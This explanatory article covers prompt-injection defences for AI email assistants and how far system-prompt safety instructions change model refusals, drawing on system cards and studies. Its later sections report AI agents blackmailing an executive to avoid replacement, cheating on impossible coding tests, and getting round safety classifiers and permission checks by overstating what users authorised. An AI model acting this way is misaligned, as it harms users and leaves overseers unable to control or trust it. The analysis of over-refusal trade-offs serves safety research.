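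| Read emails separately | A fresh model run reads each email and may return only "urgent" or "not urgent" | Detail, and comparisons between emails |
| Remove tools | Once an email is in the context, the tool for sending mail is no longer available | Automatic replies |
| Require approval | The customer confirms each outgoing message | Time and attention |

If a separate model run reads each email, the stranger's email can at worst get itself marked as urgent. It can't affect how the assistant sorts the other emails, because they are never in the same context. This restriction suits sorting and filtering, where each item gets a short answer and the items don't depend on each other.

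Approval allows the widest range of tasks, but it protects only customers who read what they approve. Someone who confirms thirty harmless messages a day will probably pay little attention to the thirty-first. Approval works better when the program requests it rarely and shows the exact text and address instead of the assistant's description of them, which the planted email may have influenced.

### Preventing every injection or limiting the damage

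GPT-Red and the probes are meant to make injections fail. In March 2026, OpenAI set out a different aim, designing agents "so that the impact of manipulation is constrained, even if it succeeds". It compared an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the employer trains its staff and also has a computer system that limits how much each of them can refund.

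OpenAI decides where such limits belong by looking for a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an incoming email. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as following a link or sending data to a third party. An attack needs both, so an operator that can't remove the source can restrict the sink.

In ChatGPT, a safeguard called Safe Url checks whether the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent look for another way. OpenAI uses the same mechanism when its browser Atlas opens a page and when Deep Research runs a search. This kind of check targets a step that both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak relied on, sending private details out inside a web address. It would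 also have to cover indirect routes, since EchoLeak got its data out through an approved Microsoft service.

The two aims differ most when the attacker improves. Opus 5 failed much more often against the stronger version of Shade, which shows that an operator can't use a success rate measured today to predict how much it could lose next year. If the payment system refuses any transfer above £50, a hijacked agent can lose at most £50 per transfer, however good the attack is. The operator would also need a daily limit, because an attacker could otherwise repeat the transfer a hundred times.

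Limits alone would still be a poor defence. A £50 cap is expensive if attackers reach it every day, and constant requests for confirmation would train users to click through them. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and Safe Url is meant to stop the rest. It expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such manipulation better than a person one day, but says that using one won't always be feasible or affordable. OpenAI still calls prompt injection an open challenge for its browser agent, despite several layers of safeguards. An operator deciding which tools to give an assistant should therefore assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and use the model's resistance to make that rare.

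Some attacks do harm without using a sink that an operator could restrict. The stranger's email might persuade the assistant to leave a contract deadline out of the morning summary. No money moves and no data leaves the mailbox, so a spending cap doesn't apply, Safe Url has nothing to detect, and CaMeL would allow every step. The customer then depends on the model's training, on a probe that happens to flag the email, or on reading the mail themselves.

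## How much safety do instructions in a system prompt add?

Operators also write safety instructions for conversations without injected text. A customer may ask an assistant about drug doses or mention suicidal thoughts, and the operator can add a rule for each case to the system prompt. The rule takes effect in the next conversation, and adding it requires no access to the model's weights. Running the same model with and without the prompt shows how much safety the prompt adds.

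### One model, two settings

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic made this comparison for four models. It tested each one through its developer API with no system prompt, then on claude.ai, its chat service, with the default system prompt (a near-final version for Fable 5.1). Neither setting included the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, such as real-time probes.

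The first test used single requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Some were harmful, and others were benign but touched on sensitive subjects. A response to a harmful request counted as harmless if it didn't facilitate the harm.

| Model | Harmless responses, no prompt | Harmless responses, default prompt | Benign requests refused, no prompt | Benign requests refused, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
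| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worst of the four on harmful requests, failing on 533 of every 10,000. With one, it failed on 47, practically level with the best, but it also refused 34 of every 10,000 benign requests, up from none.

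Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many sensitive requests are harmful. At these rates, the prompt prevents more harmful responses than it adds unnecessary refusals if at least one in 15 sensitive requests is harmful. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, it adds about 70 unnecessary refusals for every harmful response it prevents. An operator might accept that because a harmful response can do much more damage than a refusal, but the table alone isn't enough to decide whether they should.

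The failures were also less serious than they sound. Without a system prompt, most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and many of the responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use.

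### Larger gains in long conversations

The prompt made a much bigger difference when the risk emerged over several messages. For these tests, Anthropic's policy experts described a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The table shows the share of conversations that passed without a system prompt and with the default one.

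| Subject | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% → 94% | 69% → 90% | 63% → 90% | 58% → 100% |
| Child safety | 84% → 100% | 86% → 99% | 88% → 96% | 88% → 98% |
| Election integrity | 90% → 88% | 91% → 91% | 91% → 87% | 88% → 93% |

Fable 5.1's scores on suicide and self-harm have wide margins of error (±14 points without the prompt and ±7 with it), but the two ranges don't overlap. On single requests about the same subject, the model scored 99.30 percent without the prompt, so an operator who tested only single requests would have seen almost no room for improvement.

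Reviewers who read the conversations found that the model sometimes helped before finding out what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. An instruction in the system prompt could plausibly help with both problems, because it stays in the context while the user's account of the situation changes. Anthropic says the default prompt partly corrected them.

The prompt made no clear difference to conversations about elections, where the changes were all small and went in both directions. A good result on one subject is therefore weak evidence about another. Anthropic compared the full default prompt with no prompt, so we can't tell from its figures which sentences helped. It reports no refusal rate for harmless conversations of similar length, so we also can't tell whether the large gains on self-harm came with more refusals of harmless requests.

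### More caution or better judgement?

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising them or because it has become more likely to refuse any request. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which treats a decision as comparing a noisy measurement with a threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies this theory to 13 models.

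Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA (for "false alarms") the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50 percent gives 0, 84 percent gives about 1, and 16 percent gives about −1. Discriminability, d', is high when a model refuses many unsafe requests and few safe ones. The response criterion, c, is lower when the model is readier to refuse requests of either kind.

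Suppose an operator tries two changes to a model:

| Version | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| First change | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Second change | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

Both changes raise refusals of unsafe requests equally, so they would score the same on a test made up only of unsafe requests. But the first only makes the model more cautious, while the second makes it better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

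Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or offering safe help. They wrote each family at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt might only tell the model to be "safety-first". An explicit one stated when to refuse, and the clearest also stated what to do in doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, which made 72 prompts in total. The user's requests stayed the same.

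They measured each factor's influence with partial η², which runs from 0 to 1. It is the factor's share of the variation that the other factors don't explain, so the values in a column can add up to more than 1.

| Factor | Influence on d' | Influence on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .014 | .188 |

The choice of model had the largest effect on both measures. Prompts mainly changed how inclined the models were to refuse. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under the prompts that prioritised refusing (average c of 0.30) than under those that prioritised answering (0.55). For a model with a d' of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 82 percent and refusals of safe ones from about 4 to 7 percent.

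Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse, but had no detectable effect on d'. The prompt family had a small effect on d', which averaged 2.46 with prompts that prioritised answering and 2.25 with those that told the model to rely on evidence, the reverse of what an operator might expect. Among the ten open models, d' ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. An operator who needs better judgement will therefore usually gain more by changing the model than by rewriting the prompt.

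There is less evidence for the strongest models. The ten open models each received 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30, because of the cost. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only eight of which were unsafe, the prompt family still had a much larger effect on c than on d'. The absolute values of d' changed with the set of requests, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

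A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, sorted the responses into categories without seeing the requests. One person checked 105 responses from the three strongest models and agreed with the final labels 69 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements involved the "safe help" category. The calculation counts everything except a refusal as a failure to refuse, so a model gets no credit for answering a dangerous question with a safe alternative.

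Prompts that asked for safe help raised its share of responses from 2.8 to 6.8 percent, and those that asked for clarification raised clarifying questions from 32 to 47 percent. An operator can therefore influence what a cautious model does instead of answering, an effect that d' and c don't measure.

The experiment's prompts were also only a few sentences long and mostly general. "Be safety-first" doesn't tell a model which requests are dangerous, so unsurprisingly it doesn't help the model recognise them. A long prompt with specific knowledge might help. For instance, part of the claude.ai prompt tells the model not to suggest substitutes for self-harm that involve physical discomfort, a practice that is clinically contested.

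### The same formulas on Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's comparison offers a rough check on this, because its default prompt is longer and more specific. Putting its rates for single requests into the two formulas gives:

| Model | d', no prompt | d', default prompt | c, no prompt | c, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Sonnet 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.34 | −0.12 |
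| Fable 5 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 0.92 | −0.04 |

For all three models, c fell clearly, while d' rose slightly for one and fell for the other two, as Gupta and Tanwisuth also found. Fable 5.1 is missing because it refused no benign requests without a system prompt, and z has no finite value at zero. Fable 5's fall in d' is uncertain because its refusal rate of 0.01 percent on benign requests rests on very few refusals.

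The calculation treats every harmless response as a refusal, but Anthropic also counts safe redirections as harmless. Its rate for benign requests counts only refusals. The values in this table therefore measure something different from Gupta and Tanwisuth's and can't be compared with them directly. They also depend heavily on the assumption that a bell curve holds far out in its tails, where one extra refusal in a thousand changes z a lot.

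The figures give little sign that the default prompt improved the models' judgement on single requests, but the prompt can still be useful. The developer of a service for the general public, some of whom are in distress, may have good reason to want a more cautious model than the developer of a tool for pharmacists. A prompt lets each developer choose how cautious the model is without retraining it, as long as the model can already tell most of the requests apart.

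### Prohibitions on agents

An agent can do harm without answering a harmful question, for example by cheating on a task or going beyond what its user allowed. Operators often try to prevent this with an explicit ban.

In 2025, Anthropic tested such bans in a study of "agentic misalignment". Models from several companies worked as email agents for an invented firm. In one scenario, the agent learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair, and many models threatened to reveal the affair. Instructions not to endanger people and not to use colleagues' private lives as leverage made blackmail less common, but some models still blackmailed the executive. This is evidence that a plain ban can fail under pressure. It doesn't show how often current agents ignore one, because Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the agent few other ways to avoid replacement,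 and the models are now old.

A newer model can follow a ban better than its predecessor even when its default behaviour is no better. Anthropic gave two Claude models coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. According to the technology site allthings.how, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. With a system prompt against cheating, the rate fell to 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6 and 12.5 percent for Opus 4.7. The ban lowered the rate about four times as much in the newer model, an improvement that the default rates alone don't show.

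Newer models seem to have improved further. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. It also says Claude Opus 5.5 is "much less likely than recent models" to act outside the boundaries it is given (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

Some failures remain in real use. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. However, that rate still allows up to 100 cases per million outputs, and an agent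 that works all day produces many outputs.

Agents also refuse harmful work less reliably than chatbots do. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, in Claude Code with its default system prompt. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 percent of the attempts and Opus 5 refused 83.6 percent. Anthropic doesn't report a run without the prompt, so we can't tell how much it helped, but the models failed far more often with it than they did with the claude.ai prompt in the chat tests. According to Anthropic, the newer Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared in its coding and computer-use tests, and the highest rate of helping with legitimate security work.

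### Who can remove the instructions

A safety instruction protects people only while it is in the context, and the person who decides whether to include it may be the one most likely to misuse the model. A developer who uses Fable 5.1 through the API starts without the claude.ai prompt, and therefore with the lower scores. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards, especially where users may be in distress, but careless developers may never read that advice and malicious ones have no reason to follow it.

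Anthropic can still apply its probes and monitoring to API customers because it controls the service that runs the model. The maker of an open model loses that control once people download it. Anyone who runs the model can delete the recommended system prompt, so instructions there add nothing against someone determined to misuse the model, and any remaining protection has to come from the weights.

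Whoever controls the system prompt can also use it to make the model behave worse, as happened with the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than Sonnet 4.6, although it improved on most other measures of alignment. When Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it followed system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false more often than recent Claude models did.

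Neumann and colleagues point out that the model's maker, the operator and the user don't necessarily see one another's instructions. An operator may therefore add a rule that duplicates or contradicts one from the maker, and then misjudge which rule caused a change in behaviour.

### Quick repairs between trainings

The case for prompts as a safety measure is strongest when a trusted operator needs to correct a known fault quickly. Shortly before Fable 5.1's launch, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. It did so only in responses that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support, but Anthropic still considered it undesirable. The company added an instruction to the claude.ai prompt not to describe self-harm as effective, even when users do. The instruction partly corrected the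 fault without delaying the release for more training.

A system prompt can also correct information that has become outdated since training. The claude.ai prompt directs users with signs of an eating disorder to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because the older NEDA helpline has closed. A model trained on years of web pages that recommend the old number may well keep suggesting it, and one sentence in the context can prevent that.

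These repairs are easy to test and reverse, but they last only as long as the model they were written for. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared the leaked prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found that the rules on lists and bullet points had changed, though both versions ban bullet points in refusals. Breunig concludes that model quirks and product design keep changing, so prompts have to change too. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* also includes advice on instructions written for earlier models. An old safety rule may be unnecessary on a new model, or make it too cautious, so an operator should repeat the comparison with and without the prompt after every upgrade.

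There is also a risk that a quick fix in the system prompt becomes permanent. In earlier releases, Anthropic had seen Claude models refuse a request and then supply related detail, and it says the claude.ai prompt substantially reduces the problem. Yet without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse on this than Opus 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5's harmless rate on single requests was also slightly below Opus 5's, again mainly because of illegal drugs. Customers on claude.ai may hardly notice such a decline, but developers who use the model without a system prompt are fully exposed to it.

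Anthropic may have reason to leave caution to the prompt, since legitimate operators want different levels of it. A charity that hands out clean needles, for example, needs the kind of detail that the test marks as a failure, and a model trained never to give that detail could not help it with this. Relying on the prompt makes less sense for behaviour that no operator should want, because each new operator then has to discover and repair the fault.

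Each repair also adds to the instructions the model has to follow at once, so if an operator never removes old ones, a new one may eventually weaken them.

### Regulating the text of a prompt

Governments have started to treat system prompts as something they can inspect and constrain. Neumann and colleagues examine two examples, the US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. System prompts are an attractive target for regulation because an official can read and understand a page of instructions, unlike billions of weights.

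According to Neumann and colleagues, this approach assumes that reading the instructions reveals what the company intends the system to do, and that writing a constraint into them makes the system follow it. They warn that a rule based on these assumptions could create a "false sense of control", because a government can regulate the text without controlling how the system behaves.

Anthropic's results support that warning but also show its limits. The same default prompt greatly improved conversations about self-harm but had no measurable effect on those about elections, and nobody could have predicted this by reading it. Still, the text clearly mattered for self-harm, where the effect was large for all four models. Companies can also change a prompt within hours, and Neumann and colleagues note that they often do so to fix a problem that has just appeared, so the prompt an inspector reads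 may no longer be in use a month later.

A regulator would learn more by also asking for a dated record of every change to the prompt, and for test results with and without it on both harmful and benign requests. The results without the prompt matter most for models that other companies build on, because those companies may never use the maker's instructions. The results on benign requests matter because a company could otherwise meet almost any safety target by telling its model to refuse more.
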